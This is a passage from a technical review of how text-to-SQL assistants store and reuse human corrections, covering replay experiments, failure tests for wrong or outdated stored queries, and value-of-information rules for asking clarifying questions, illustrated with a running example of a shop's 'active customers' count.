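In *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern at the bank JPMorganChase. They randomly split the questions for each BIRD development database in half. GPT-4o wrote the queries and also played the expert, who could see the correct query and BIRD's explanatory notes. With stored pairs, accuracy on new questions rose from 34.1% to 47.0%. When the prompt also contained lessons the model had drawn from the expert's comments, accuracy was only 43.7%.

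The lessons did help a version that worked step by step and wrote its own searches of the memory. Pairs again accounted for most of the gain, raising accuracy from 32.4% to 49.4%. Adding lessons, subtasks and facts about the database to the memory brought it to 51.3%. That further 1.9-point gain is small for an average of three runs, but it fits the idea that a model needs to reason about a comment before it can use it.

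Cook and colleagues also gave the system its past questions again, without the expert. It had eventually solved 92.0% of them with feedback and stored the correct queries, but the simple version with pairs now got only 77.4% right. Snowflake's shortcut of returning the stored SQL for an exact match would avoid this loss.

Comments are more useful when a sentence can express the whole requirement. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, Gallego (2026) had a model turn the feedback it received into general guidelines and save them in text files. Before a new task, the model listed the file names and opened the files that seemed relevant. Another model scored the answers against a hidden list of criteria. Over 12 mixed tasks, mostly writing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with this memory and 0.52 without it.

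The version without memory never received the feedback, so the comparison shows the value of learning the hidden criteria, not the advantage of files over other kinds of storage. One guideline told the model to describe colours as sounds. That instruction and the month the shop's fiscal year begins can each be stated in one line, which a person can easily check and edit. A join across five tables is much harder to put into a guideline.

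### When users accept too quickly

In their main experiments, Urban and colleagues simulated a user who never accepted a wrong result. They then tested a careless user, who comments once and accepts whatever query comes next. With the careless user, Sonnet's gain from pairs on BIRD fell from 4.5 points to 1.4, and its gain from pairs and summaries together fell from 6.2 to 3.3.

The pairs still helped, which is a little surprising. Urban and colleagues suggest that a query with some wrong details still reflects one round of feedback, so it can prevent common mistakes. At the shop, such a query might exclude the test accounts but use the wrong quarter. Haiku's gain hardly changed, from 7.4 points to about 7. Perhaps the smaller model mainly needed examples of how queries on these databases look, which even partly wrong queries can provide.

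This user was careless only about accepting results. The comment still came from a model that had seen the correct query, whereas a hurried employee may write a vague or mistaken comment and then accept the result. The careless user also never gave up, so questions that would otherwise have left nothing in the store now contributed a query. Urban and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted queries were wrong, so a company that knows its own error rate can't easily apply the result. Wrong entries also couldn't lead to more wrong entries in this test, because the answers to future questions were never stored.

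Despite these limits, the test is directly relevant to the approval step. Sonnet lost about two thirds of its gain when the user stopped checking the final result, even though the comments were as well informed as before.

### Storing the mistake with the correction

A question-query pair records the corrected query but not the faulty one it replaced. Some systems store both queries, so that the model can detect the same mistake in a new draft.

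Jain and Yang (2024), in *Context-Aware SQL Error Correction Using Few-Shot Learning*, built such a store at NVIDIA. Each entry contains a question, the faulty query, the correct query, any error message and the edits that turn one query into the other. When a new query fails to run, the system retrieves the most similar entries and asks the model to try again. This raised accuracy on 3,425 synthetic questions from 72.5% to 76.4%. Showing the model only the database's error message raised it to 75.4%, so the store added one percentage point.

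Jain and Yang also report that the method fixed 39.2% of failures, but this counts only queries that crashed. The method didn't try to repair silent errors, which made up the other 64% of wrong queries.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Memo-SQL*, also try to correct queries that run. Each entry in their store has five parts: the question, the correct query, a faulty query, the types of error in it and advice on fixing them. Most correction loops look for similar questions, but here the basic idea is to look for similar mistakes:

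D = arg top-k over i of sim(y_err, y_err⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here y_err is the new draft, y_err⁽ⁱ⁾ is the faulty query in entry i, and sim measures how similar they are. D contains the k entries with the highest similarity. In practice, the system compares the question together with a skeleton of the query. It goes through the 40 nearest entries in order and drops any whose error types all appear in an entry it has already kept. Usually three to five remain. One model call then criticises the draft using these examples, and another revises it.

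On a corrected version of BIRD's development set, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, from 66.4% to 68.5%. Unexpectedly, the four most similar entries did no better (67.5%) than four random ones (67.6%). Only the filter for varied error types improved accuracy further.

The likely reason is that the entries came from BIRD's training questions, which concern different databases from the test questions. The store therefore couldn't contain facts about the test databases, such as the meaning of account type 9. It could only help the model avoid general faults, such as returning the wrong columns, and a varied list does that better than four examples of the same fault. Including the mistakes may add little, because a method that retrieved only correct queries reached 67.4%. The result supports giving the model a checklist of typical errors, but it is weak evidence about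 corrections from a company's own staff.

No user took part in building this store. A model produced the errors, the correct queries came from the test set, and a model wrote the advice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may shrink if real users run into different mistakes.

### Testing a correction and limiting its use

A correction that worked once may do harm when a later question only looks similar. Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *COUNTERMEM*, store a correction only after a program has tested it, and attach a condition for its use. When a query fails, a model proposes up to four small edits. The program runs each one on a copy of the database in the same state as before. An edit qualifies if

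Δ(a′) = U(H(s, a′)) − U(o) > 0.05

where a′ is the edited query, s is the state of the task and the database, H is the check, o is the outcome of the original query and U turns an outcome into a score between 0 and 1. In other words, the edit must clearly improve the result, and it isn't enough that the query runs.

In their example, a question asks for people who are at least 18, but the query uses `age > 18`. The stored record contains the change to `age >= 18` and the condition that the question must include the boundary value. If a later question asks for people strictly over 18, the system should leave the record out. For the shop, the condition could be that the question is about customers, so the correction wouldn't apply when the engineer wants to count the test accounts.

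The model first drafts its query without any memory. The system then retrieves up to three records, and a small network, trained by trial and error, picks one or none. If it picks none, the draft stays unchanged. In *Learning to Retrieve*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) also train the selection step. On a multi-turn conversation test, their agent succeeded more often than agents that chose memories by similarity.

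Pu and colleagues tested COUNTERMEM with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in two kinds of agent. ReAct acts and responds to feedback, while Reflexion also writes notes about its failed attempts. The stored corrections raised ReAct's score by 16.8 points on BIRD and 23.6 on Spider. Reflexion, which scored much higher without the corrections, gained 9.2 and 13.8. These are large gains, but the evaluation used only 40 SQL tasks. In both agents, one of the older memory methods scored about two points higher than COUNTERMEM on SQL.

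To find out what caused the gains, Pu and colleagues removed parts of the method and averaged the results over mathematics, coding, SQL and logic problems. The full method improved ReAct by 18.5 points. Storing proposed corrections without testing them improved it by 5.2 points, and supplying random records from the tested store improved it by 0.6. They also built tasks that resembled an old one but made its correction wrong. On these tasks, 11.8% of the uses of memory did harm, rising to 34.2% when they removed the conditions stored with the corrections. A store that keeps only the corrected query lacks these conditions unless a person adds them.

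The program compares each result with the reference answer and tells the system whether it is right, even while the system works on the future questions. A company rarely has such a check, because if the shop had a reference answer for every question, it wouldn't need a query system. Without one, a program could confirm that an edited query runs, but a person would have to judge whether the number is what the manager asked for. The experiment therefore shows how valuable a reliable verdict is, but doesn't settle who would give it.

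MIRA, the system from Liu and colleagues, comes closer to the shop's situation because it needs no reference answer for the new question. It splits each confirmed correction into separate repairs by undoing one group of edits at a time and checking against the question and the data whether that group was necessary. For a new query, it searches for repairs that may apply, checks in the database whether the same fault is present, and adapts only the repairs for which it is.

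Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an old correction that made three changes: it kept only customers with an order, removed duplicates and kept only active customers. The new query only needs its duplicates removed. Copying the whole correction would wrongly drop customers from the result, so MIRA transfers only the removal of duplicates. GenEdit's fragments serve a similar purpose, but MIRA also checks whether each repair is needed.

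MIRA repaired 261 wrong queries and broke 18 correct ones when applied to 1,785 queries from three text-to-SQL systems, about one new error for every 14 repairs. Accuracy rose by 16.53 points on BIRD and by 8.78 on ScienceBenchmark, another public test set. But only some of the questions raised by such a check can be resolved from the data. For example, a program can check whether the table contains inactive customers, but if the manager's wording is vague, it can't determine whether she wants to include them.

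### What a replay leaves out

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small, so it's unclear how much the strongest current models would gain. Pairs helped Haiku more than Sonnet on BIRD and Fiben, which suggests that better models gain less. But in the experiments by Pu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2026, started above 57% on SQL in both agents and still gained 14.1 points in one and 18.7 in the other.

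A stored correction can teach a model general SQL skill or a local fact. A stronger model probably needs fewer reminders about general skill, such as not returning an extra column, so gains like Memo-SQL's two points may well disappear as models improve. It still needs undocumented local facts, such as the meaning of type 9. The experiments don't separate the two effects, but a researcher could do so by comparing corrections from the same database with corrections from unrelated databases.

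The database also doesn't change during a replay. Between May and August, the shop might rename a table or change its definition of "active", and the query from May could then be wrong. Cook and colleagues warn that memories may become less reliable as the schema changes, but their experiment doesn't include such a change. Random halves of a test set may also resemble each other more than two real periods would. Cook and colleagues found that accuracy tended to rise with the share of future questions that needed nearly the same background note as a stored question. A company whose staff ask the same things every month could therefore gain much more than one whose questions are mostly new.

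The greatest uncertainty is whether the methods of Urban and colleagues work as well with human feedback, which they say remains open. They used a model to simulate the user, and its feedback wasn't helpful when it had only the information that the query writer had. This is one reason they showed it the correct answer. A real employee knows more than the model about the business but has no reference query to compare with.

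Madaan and colleagues did allow for users who often say nothing. The system's memory filled more slowly, and accuracy later caught up. But their program chose at random which mistakes to leave uncorrected, whereas people are more likely to miss a mistake when the result looks plausible. If nobody at the shop doubts the figure of 41,200 active customers, the analyst never corrects the query, and the entry about test accounts never gets into the system's memory.

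## Failure tests: stored corrections that are wrong, outdated or misapplied

Most replay experiments store good corrections and then query a database that never changes. Failure tests measure the damage when a stored correction is bad or becomes outdated.

The shop's entry about test accounts could fail in four ways. The analyst may have excluded the wrong account type, so the query drops paying customers. She could have been right in May, but the shop may have started using type 9 for wholesale buyers in July. The entry may be right for counting customers but wrong when an engineer asks how many test accounts logged in. Or a second analyst may have saved a query that includes type 9, so the model receives two contradictory entries.

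Most experiments on these failures come from general research on AI agent memory, and few involve SQL, so the damage may be larger or smaller in a query system.

### Wrong entries

Suppose 5% of the entries in a store are wrong and the system retrieves five for each question. If the five are independent draws, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95⁵, so the chance that the prompt contains at least one wrong entry is

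1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226,

or about 23%. An error rate that sounds tolerable for the store therefore affects nearly one prompt in four.

Entries retrieved by similarity aren't independent draws, though, because they all resemble the question and so also resemble one another. Similar entries often share a mistake. Jin and Zhu found clusters of shared mistakes in BIRD's reference queries. Five queries about Californian schools omit the filter that separates schools from school districts, and six queries about an online forum confuse a post's editors with its owner.

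If each of the five entries retrieved for a prompt still has a 5% chance of being wrong, the prompt contains 0.25 wrong entries on average, however the mistakes cluster. If wrong entries never appear together, 25% of prompts contain one, slightly more than if the errors were independent. If they always appear in groups of five, only 5% of prompts are affected, but the model sees no correct examples in those prompts.

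The 5% figure can mislead because it measures the share of entries that are wrong, not how often the system retrieves those entries. If the wrong entries concern active customers, and so do half of the staff's questions, the system will retrieve them far more often than the calculation predicts. Wrong entries about a discontinued product may do no harm.

A wrong entry in the prompt matters only if the model follows it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using three agents that save finished tasks and retrieve similar ones as demonstrations. One of them, EHRAgent, is close to a query system because it writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Correction loops depend on this tendency,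 but it also leads the agent to copy mistakes.

Each agent worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four rules for what to save. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent saved | EHRAgent | Driving agent | Intrusion-detection agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every output | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that an LLM judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
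| Outputs that agreed with the reference | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for two of the agents and made no real difference to the third. Having an LLM judge what to save, the kind of check SQLGenie relies on, nearly doubled EHRAgent's score but left the driving agent doing worse than with its initial examples alone.

Xiong and colleagues also traced how errors spread in the driving agent. They repeated each run with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. When the agent saved every output, or every output the LLM approved, it fell further behind this error-free version over time, because it copied a flawed output, saved the copy and later copied that. Under the strictest rule, the gap closed over about 2,000 tasks. That rule stands in for a human reviewer who never makes mistakes, because a program applied it by comparing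 each output with the reference.

### When the expert is wrong

People who write reference queries for test sets usually have more time and more checks than an analyst correcting a chatbot. BIRD used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45% of its examples in one round of validation and 5% in a second. Jin and Zhu still found errors in more than half of the examples they checked from each set. SQL experts at Arcwise had earlier audited the same BIRD examples and missed 102 of the 263 flawed ones.

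In both sets, the most common fault was misunderstanding the data or the schema, which affected about 58% of the flawed examples. The missing schools filter is one such case. The annotators had marked the column it needs as "unuseful" in the table description, so anyone relying on that description would have repeated the mistake.

These rates probably overstate how often a company's own corrections are wrong. In BIRD, 78 of the flawed examples involve an ambiguous question, and an annotator who is new to a database knows less about it than an analyst who uses it every day. Even so, the rates suggest that 5% is optimistic. If 20% of the entries were wrong, the same calculation shows that 67% of prompts would contain at least one wrong entry.

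When Jin and Zhu re-ranked the 16 systems on their corrected questions, the system in first place dropped to seventh. The new order correlated only weakly with the old one, at 0.32, where identical orders would give 1.

CHESS, the system that rose to first place, was originally marked wrong on 12 questions where only the reference query was at fault. Repairing the references changed those marks to right, and 11 of CHESS's 12 queries matched the repaired versions. A reviewer who trusted the original references would have replaced CHESS's correct queries with wrong ones and stored the wrong ones as corrections.

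A human correction is usually better evidence than the model's first draft, but it is still a claim somebody made at a particular time for a particular reason. Storing the author, date and reason with each correction makes it easier for a colleague to question it later. An AI reviewer can help with the approval step. On BIRD, experts upheld 83% of the objections from Jin and Zhu's agent, which is high enough to be useful, but a company that accepted every objection automatically would also change some correct entries.

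### Outdated entries

A stored correction can become wrong even if nobody edits it. If the shop renames its table of logins, the problem is easy to notice because the stored query fails with an error message. But if the shop starts using account type 9 for wholesale buyers, the query still runs and returns a wrong result with no warning, and that result still carries the analyst's approval.

*EvoSchema* (2026) measures how well models choose the right tables after a schema changes, with a score that penalises both missing and unnecessary tables. A model trained only on the original schemas scored 89.8 out of 100 on those schemas, 88.8 after researchers renamed tables, 72.0 after they split tables and 57.9 after they added new ones. The test involves no stored corrections, but it suggests that added tables are a risk for them too, because an old query normally still runs after an addition.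 If the shop begins to record app logins in a separate table, the stored query will still run but miss everyone who uses only the app.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, check an old memory before relying on it. Each model inherited six one-line memories about a company's marketing and could look up the source records of two before making a decision. One memory banned the company from reusing a certain discount, on the grounds that it had hurt customer retention. A newer record had withdrawn this ban, but nobody had updated the memory.

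The models followed the outdated memory in 116 of 150 trials, and they had not looked up its source in any of them. In the 32 trials in which they did look up the source, they always followed the newer record. When Nakayashiki reassigned one of the two look-ups to the outdated memory, the models followed the newer record in 145 of 150 trials.

So the models readily accepted the change once they saw it, but they checked the memory in only about 20% of trials when its text stated the rule, compared with 67% when it didn't. The shop's "leave out account type 9" is also worded as a settled rule, so a model may check it just as rarely.

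Showing the models the date of the latest source record beside each memory had no clear effect on what they checked. In a related test, Nakayashiki added one sentence telling them to prioritize memories that limit an action under consideration. This raised the share of decisions that followed the current record by 89 percentage points. However, the scenario is artificial, and each look-up was certain to return the current record, whereas a company's wiki may be as outdated as the correction.

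### A right entry for the wrong question

A stored correction can become too broad before anyone retrieves it, for instance when an LLM shortens "leave out the test accounts when counting customers" to "leave out the test accounts".

*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests where such losses occur. It divides a memory system's work into summarising what the user said, storing the summary and retrieving it later. For each question, a judge model checks whether the store contains any trace of the necessary fact, then whether the critical details survived, then whether the system retrieved the entry. A wrong answer is attributed to the model that wrote it only if all three checks pass. The judge agreed with human labels in 358 of 364 cases.

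In one of the texts, a character named Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved notes included the fact that he builds them and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. Without it, the model could only give a hedged answer when asked about a day with his motivation at 5.

All four systems lost conditions in this way when the text spread a rule over several sentences. A stronger internal model helped little and sometimes hurt. Retrieving more entries couldn't restore a condition that was no longer in the store. It also introduced a new error, in which the model sometimes output a statement that it had no memory of the person in the question and then based its answer on someone else's habits.

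Storing the conversation word for word avoids the failures that come from summarizing it, but Garg and colleagues found that it made scattered facts harder to retrieve together. A stored question-query pair keeps the exact SQL but lacks the written conditions of use that limited the harm in the COUNTERMEM experiments.

A system can also learn from experience which entries mislead. Xiong and colleagues deleted an entry i when the agent had retrieved it more than n times and

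(1/fᵢ) Σ Φ ≤ β

Here fᵢ is the number of times the agent retrieved the entry, Φ scores the result of each task for which it was retrieved, and β is the cutoff for the average score. For EHRAgent, the rule removed any entry that the agent had retrieved more than five times with a success rate of 70% or lower.

With reliable scores, deletion raised EHRAgent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the intrusion-detection agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. The deleted entries looked similar to the new tasks but called for different outputs. When an LLM supplied the scores, the intrusion-detection agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the LLM's misjudgements made the system delete good entries.

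A simpler rule, deleting entries that the agent hadn't retrieved recently, cut EHRAgent's store from 1,012 entries to 302 with no loss of accuracy. A company should use this rule carefully, because it could delete an important correction that is needed only once a year, such as one for the annual accounts.

### Conflicting entries

When a definition changes, somebody may save a new correction without removing the old one. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, found that the model often doesn't give the newer one priority. Precomputed memory is a model's saved internal representation of a text, which it can reuse without processing the text again. Rebuilding this memory for every new fact takes a lot of computation, so Shepard tried placing corrections beside it.

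Each test text had about 6,000 tokens and one outdated fact, and each question required the model to combine two facts. Shepard kept the 228 questions that the model answered correctly from an up-to-date text and wrongly from the outdated one. Given the outdated text and a single correction, the model answered about a third of them correctly. Accuracy was almost the same whether the correction was ordinary text or part of the saved memory. When the prompt also contained 511 updates about other facts, the model got 9% right and usually repeated the outdated answer. Adding the same amount of text that revised nothing reduced accuracy much less.

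The wording of the correction mattered far more. A correction that named the question it answered worked for 93% of questions, while a labelled value that didn't mention the question worked for 11%. But the model adopted false corrections almost as often as true ones. When Shepard put a false value into a form that named the question, the model adopted it in 88% of cases, compared with under 1% without any update.

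Nearly all of these results come from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. In a brief check, another small model, Qwen3-8B, used an ordinary correction in 58% of cases and a correction that named the question in 94%. The stronger models in Nakayashiki's experiment followed the new record almost every time, but that experiment's archive explicitly marked which record was current. A company could do the same by labelling any correction that replaces an earlier record as a replacement.

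A question-query pair always contains the question it answers. If larger models respond to wording in the same way, including the question may explain part of the pairs' success in the replay experiments, but it would make a wrong pair just as persuasive. It would also make a planted false correction more persuasive, which is another reason to control who can write to the store.

A more reliable remedy is to take the old entry out of retrieval. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give each entry a key k, which identifies its subject, and a value v. Two entries conflict when

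k₁ = k₂ and v₁ ≠ v₂.

An entry at the shop could have the key "code for test accounts" and the value 9. Once new evidence has contradicted an entry often enough, the system moves it to an archive where people can still inspect it. Archiving an entry leaves the others unchanged, unlike a rollback to an earlier checkpoint.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in a simulation in which a working approach suddenly stopped working. After the change, an agent without memory succeeded in 30.9% of tasks. An agent that kept every entry active succeeded in 21.0%, while one that archived contradicted entries succeeded in 95.0%. An agent that overwrote an old value with the latest successful one also succeeded in only 21.0%, because the old value stayed until the agent happened to succeed with a new one.

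Their analysis gives a condition under which a store does more harm than good:

ξη > b

The left side is the probability ξ that retrieval returns an outdated entry times the probability η that the model follows it. The right side, b, is the benefit from entries that are still valid. A company with many useful corrections can therefore tolerate some outdated ones, but fewer if its model copies demonstrations faithfully.

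The 95% figure is too optimistic for a query system. The simulation used fixed programs instead of a language model, and after every attempt the agent received feedback on whether it had succeeded, which a query system seldom gets.

A key can also be too broad. If the shop's key is just "active customers", finance's definition will replace marketing's, although each may be right for its own department. Garg and colleagues tested for a similar mistake with compatible facts, such as the different hats one person likes to wear. Most of the systems kept all the facts but failed to retrieve them together. At the shop, that failure would leave the model with one department's definition and no sign that another exists.

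### Safeguards and their evidence

The table matches the four failures with possible safeguards. "Untested" means that none of the studies discussed here tried the safeguard on stored corrections.

| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | Check entries before storing them | Xiong and colleagues: clear gains with a perfect check, mixed results with an LLM's |
| Outdated entry | Look up the source before use | Nakayashiki: prevented most outdated decisions |
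| Outdated entry | Re-run stored queries after a schema change | Untested |
| Outdated entry | Set an expiry date | Untested |
| Misapplied entry | Store conditions of use | COUNTERMEM: fewer harmful uses |
| Misapplied entry | Delete entries with poor results | Xiong and colleagues: helped with reliable scores, sometimes harmful with an LLM's |
| Conflicting entries | Archive the older one | Zhou and colleagues: large gain in a simulation |

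Re-running stored queries every night takes little compute and finds every query that no longer runs. Comparing the results for a past period can reveal other problems. The shop's count for January to March shouldn't change in August, so if it does, somebody has probably altered the old data or changed what a code means. But if finance shortens the period for an "active" customer from 90 days to 60, the database doesn't change, so the stored query returns the same number as before and neither check detects the error.

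An expiry date would eventually bring that query back to a person, but the right interval is hard to choose. The shop may keep its fiscal year for decades but change its account types next month. If every entry expired after three months, 1,000 entries would require roughly 15 reviews each working day, and the reviewers might soon approve them without reading them.

Linking each stored correction to the definition it depends on would be more precise, because the system could immediately flag the affected queries when the finance department changes a definition. This works only where a written definition exists, and people often store a correction because nobody had written the rule down.

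## Decision theory: when a clarifying question is worth its cost

The first time the shop's manager asks about active customers, the system has no stored correction that could help. It can answer with its best guess or ask her what she means. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, where the system estimates the probability that its reading is right and asks if the estimate is below a fixed value, say 80%. Yao and colleagues' parser applied such a rule to each piece of a query.

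Suppose the system is 70% sure that "active" means "logged in". With an 80% threshold, it will send the manager a clarifying question regardless of whether she needs the figure for investors or is just curious, although a mistake would do far more harm in the first case. It will also send the question if she has just gone into a meeting and can't reply for an hour, or if exactly as many customers logged in as bought something, so that her reply can't change the number.

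The confidence estimate may be useless. In *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick the tables and columns that a question needs. The model assigned probabilities close to 1 to wrong choices as well as right ones, so a probability threshold could hardly tell them apart.

### The value of information

Decision theory brings the stakes into the rule. The central idea, the value of information, dates from the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapt it to LLM agents. Let b(θ) be the probability that the system gives to each possible intent θ, and let U(θ, a) be the utility of action a if θ is what the user wants. If the system acts at once, the best result it can expect is

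V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a),

where the sum runs over all intents. If it asks question x first, it gets a reply y, revises its probabilities to b_y and picks the best action for those. The value of the question is the expected improvement:

VoI(x) = Σ p(y | x, b) V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible replies. The system asks if VoI(x) is greater than the cost of the question. If several questions pass this test, it picks the one with the largest difference.

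The value of information is never negative for a system that updates its probabilities correctly, because it can always ignore the reply, so the only reason not to ask a clarifying question is its cost.

Here is the calculation for the shop, with invented numbers. The likeliest reading is wrong with probability p = 0.3. An error that nobody notices costs L = 10, in whatever unit the shop prefers. A clarifying question costs q = 1, and an error that the manager notices and has corrected costs k = 2. She notices an error with probability d. If the system answers immediately, the expected cost is

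p × (d × k + (1 − d) × L).

If her reply would settle the meaning, the question has this same value, so the system should ask when that value exceeds q.

With d = 0.9, the expected cost of answering is 0.3 × (1.8 + 1) = 0.84. This is less than the cost of asking, which is 1, so the system should answer. With d = 0.5, the expected cost of answering is 0.3 × (1 + 5) = 1.8, so the system should ask. The break-even point is at about d = 0.83. The system is 70% sure in both cases, so a confidence threshold would lead to the same decision in both.

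Solving for p gives the threshold that would be correct for a given set of costs:

1 − q / (d × k + (1 − d) × L).

The system should ask when its confidence is below 64% if d = 0.9, and below 83% if d = 0.5. If the figure is for investors and an unnoticed error costs 100, the 83% threshold rises to 98%. Somebody who tunes one threshold for the whole company is therefore averaging over these situations without knowing which ones.

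The calculation assumes the reply is right. Suppose the manager misunderstands the question one time in ten and picks the wrong meaning. With d = 0.5, asking still leaves an expected cost of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the value of the question falls from 1.8 to 1.2. If she misunderstands more than about 13% of the time, the question is no longer worth asking.

### Being corrected later

The two loops are alternatives in this calculation. A system that answers at once relies on the correction loop to repair its mistakes, which works well if people notice errors and can fix them easily. If d were 1, the system would only need to compare p × k, here 0.6, with the cost of a question, and it would never ask the manager about "active".

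The store of corrections makes unnoticed errors more harmful, though. If the manager accepts a wrong figure, the system may save the query as a good example and reuse it for her colleagues. Suppose two later answers repeat the mistake, so that the total loss is 30 instead of 10. Even with d = 0.9, the expected loss from answering now is 0.3 × (1.8 + 3) = 1.44, so the system should ask. If she corrects the figure, her correction can also prevent later errors, but the system could save her reply to a clarifying question for the same purpose.

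A third option is to answer every reading and tell the user about the choice. The method in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) first decides whether a request leaves a choice open and then computes each reading separately. In simulated conversations, users of this method took about 35 to 41 fewer turns per 100 requests than users who first had to answer a question. For the shop, the system would return two labeled numbers, one for customers who logged in and one for customers who bought something.

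A clarifying question is less valuable when the system can instead give an answer for more than one reading, because it can then do better without asking. But counting turns leaves out the effort of reading a longer answer, and a manager in a hurry may copy the first number and ignore the second. According to Xu and colleagues, the commercial assistants they looked at don't offer multiple readings by default. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions that it classifies as ambiguous, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification if its authors have instructed it to. When these products answer, they use a single reading and state which one.

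### Questions that change nothing

Many systems choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about what the user wants. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ).

The shop's two readings of "active" have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so a question that settles the meaning gains 0.88 bits, the entropy of that distribution. Suppose the system also can't tell whether the manager wants to include customers in Norway, and considers both equally likely. Asking about Norway gains a full bit, so a system that chooses questions by information gain would ask that one. But if the shop has never sold anything in Norway, the reply can't change the number, and the value of information is zero.

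*Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies information gain to a set of possible SQL queries. This is closer to the goal than measuring general uncertainty about the user, because each possibility is at least a different query. Two different queries can still return the same result, so unless the system first groups queries by result, it may ask a question whose answer doesn't change what the user gets.

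A query system can check whether the answer to a clarifying question would change the result, because it can run the candidate queries before asking. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a system that asks about a choice only after it has run two queries that differ only in that choice and return different results. In the paper's example, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders add up to $100, and a pending order has no recorded amount. SQL skips missing values, so the total is $100 with or without pending orders. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, the totals become $150 and $100, and the system needs to know which one the user wants.

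The evaluation of AskWise used 120 artificial sales tasks, each with one ambiguity in meaning and three uncertain records, and 1,920 simulated conversations. A system that asked about all four points always answered correctly, but 79% of its questions were irrelevant. One that ran a single query and returned the result was wrong in 580 conversations. AskWise was always right and asked fewer than one question on average, but it had to run about 13 or 14 of the 16 possible combinations of query and data. This takes little computation on a small database but may be impractical on a large one.

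These results depend on a complete list of possible readings and on truthful replies. The test also applies only to the current data. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues took pairs of queries for ambiguous questions and swapped two values in one column of the database. In 424 of 1,206 eligible cases, the two queries gave the same result before the swap and different results after it. If defining "active" by logins or by purchases happens to give the same count in May, a system with a correction loop can reasonably skip the question, but it shouldn't then save the query as the settled meaning of "active".

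### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a system called REVOIR that estimates the value of information with an LLM. For ambiguous questions it works as follows:

1. The LLM proposes five guesses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The system scales the scores so that they add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities.
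2. It drafts an answer, and the LLM rates how well this answer would serve a user with each of the five intents. The weighted average is the value of answering now.
3. It drafts five clarifying questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and rates that.
4. If the user can object to an answer, it also simulates the corrections and the answers that would follow.
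5. It subtracts the cost of the messages and asks the best question only if that beats answering.

The fourth step is unusual, since most earlier work assumes that the conversation ends with the answer. REVOIR estimates the value of answering as

R + (1 − w) × (R′ − C),

where R is the expected score of the immediate answer, w is the weight of the likeliest intent, R′ is the expected score after a correction and C is the cost of the correction. The factor 1 − w stands for the probability that the user will correct the answer. For the shop it would be 0.3, the same as the probability that the likeliest reading is wrong. The formula thus treats every error as one that the user notices, which amounts to setting d = 1.

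That is a fair assumption for the first test, CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous general-knowledge questions. One model played the user and knew the intended meaning, and another scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. For the two methods with adjustable budgets, it shows the settings that led to about four questions when the user couldn't make corrections.

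| Method | Questions, without corrections | Score | Questions, with corrections | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Model decides for itself (ReAct) | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| Information gain | 3.81 | 0.531 | 4.08 | 1.24 | 0.565 |
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.544 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 0.562 |

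REVOIR's advantage in the scores is slight, and it disappears once the user can make corrections. The systems differ more clearly in how many questions they ask. When correction was possible, REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions as when it wasn't, while the system with the uncertainty threshold asked far more. REVOIR therefore behaves as the theory predicts and leaves the user with less to do for about the same result.

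In the second test, ADAPT, an agent prepares meals for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With a few example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked, even though this test barely penalized questions.

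Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make this trade-off without help. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at reasoning settings above "low", and its scores didn't improve consistently. The extra reasoning seems to go into writing a better answer for the interpretation the model has already chosen. At the shop, a higher setting might produce more careful SQL for one meaning of "logged in" and make the manager less likely to hear about the other.

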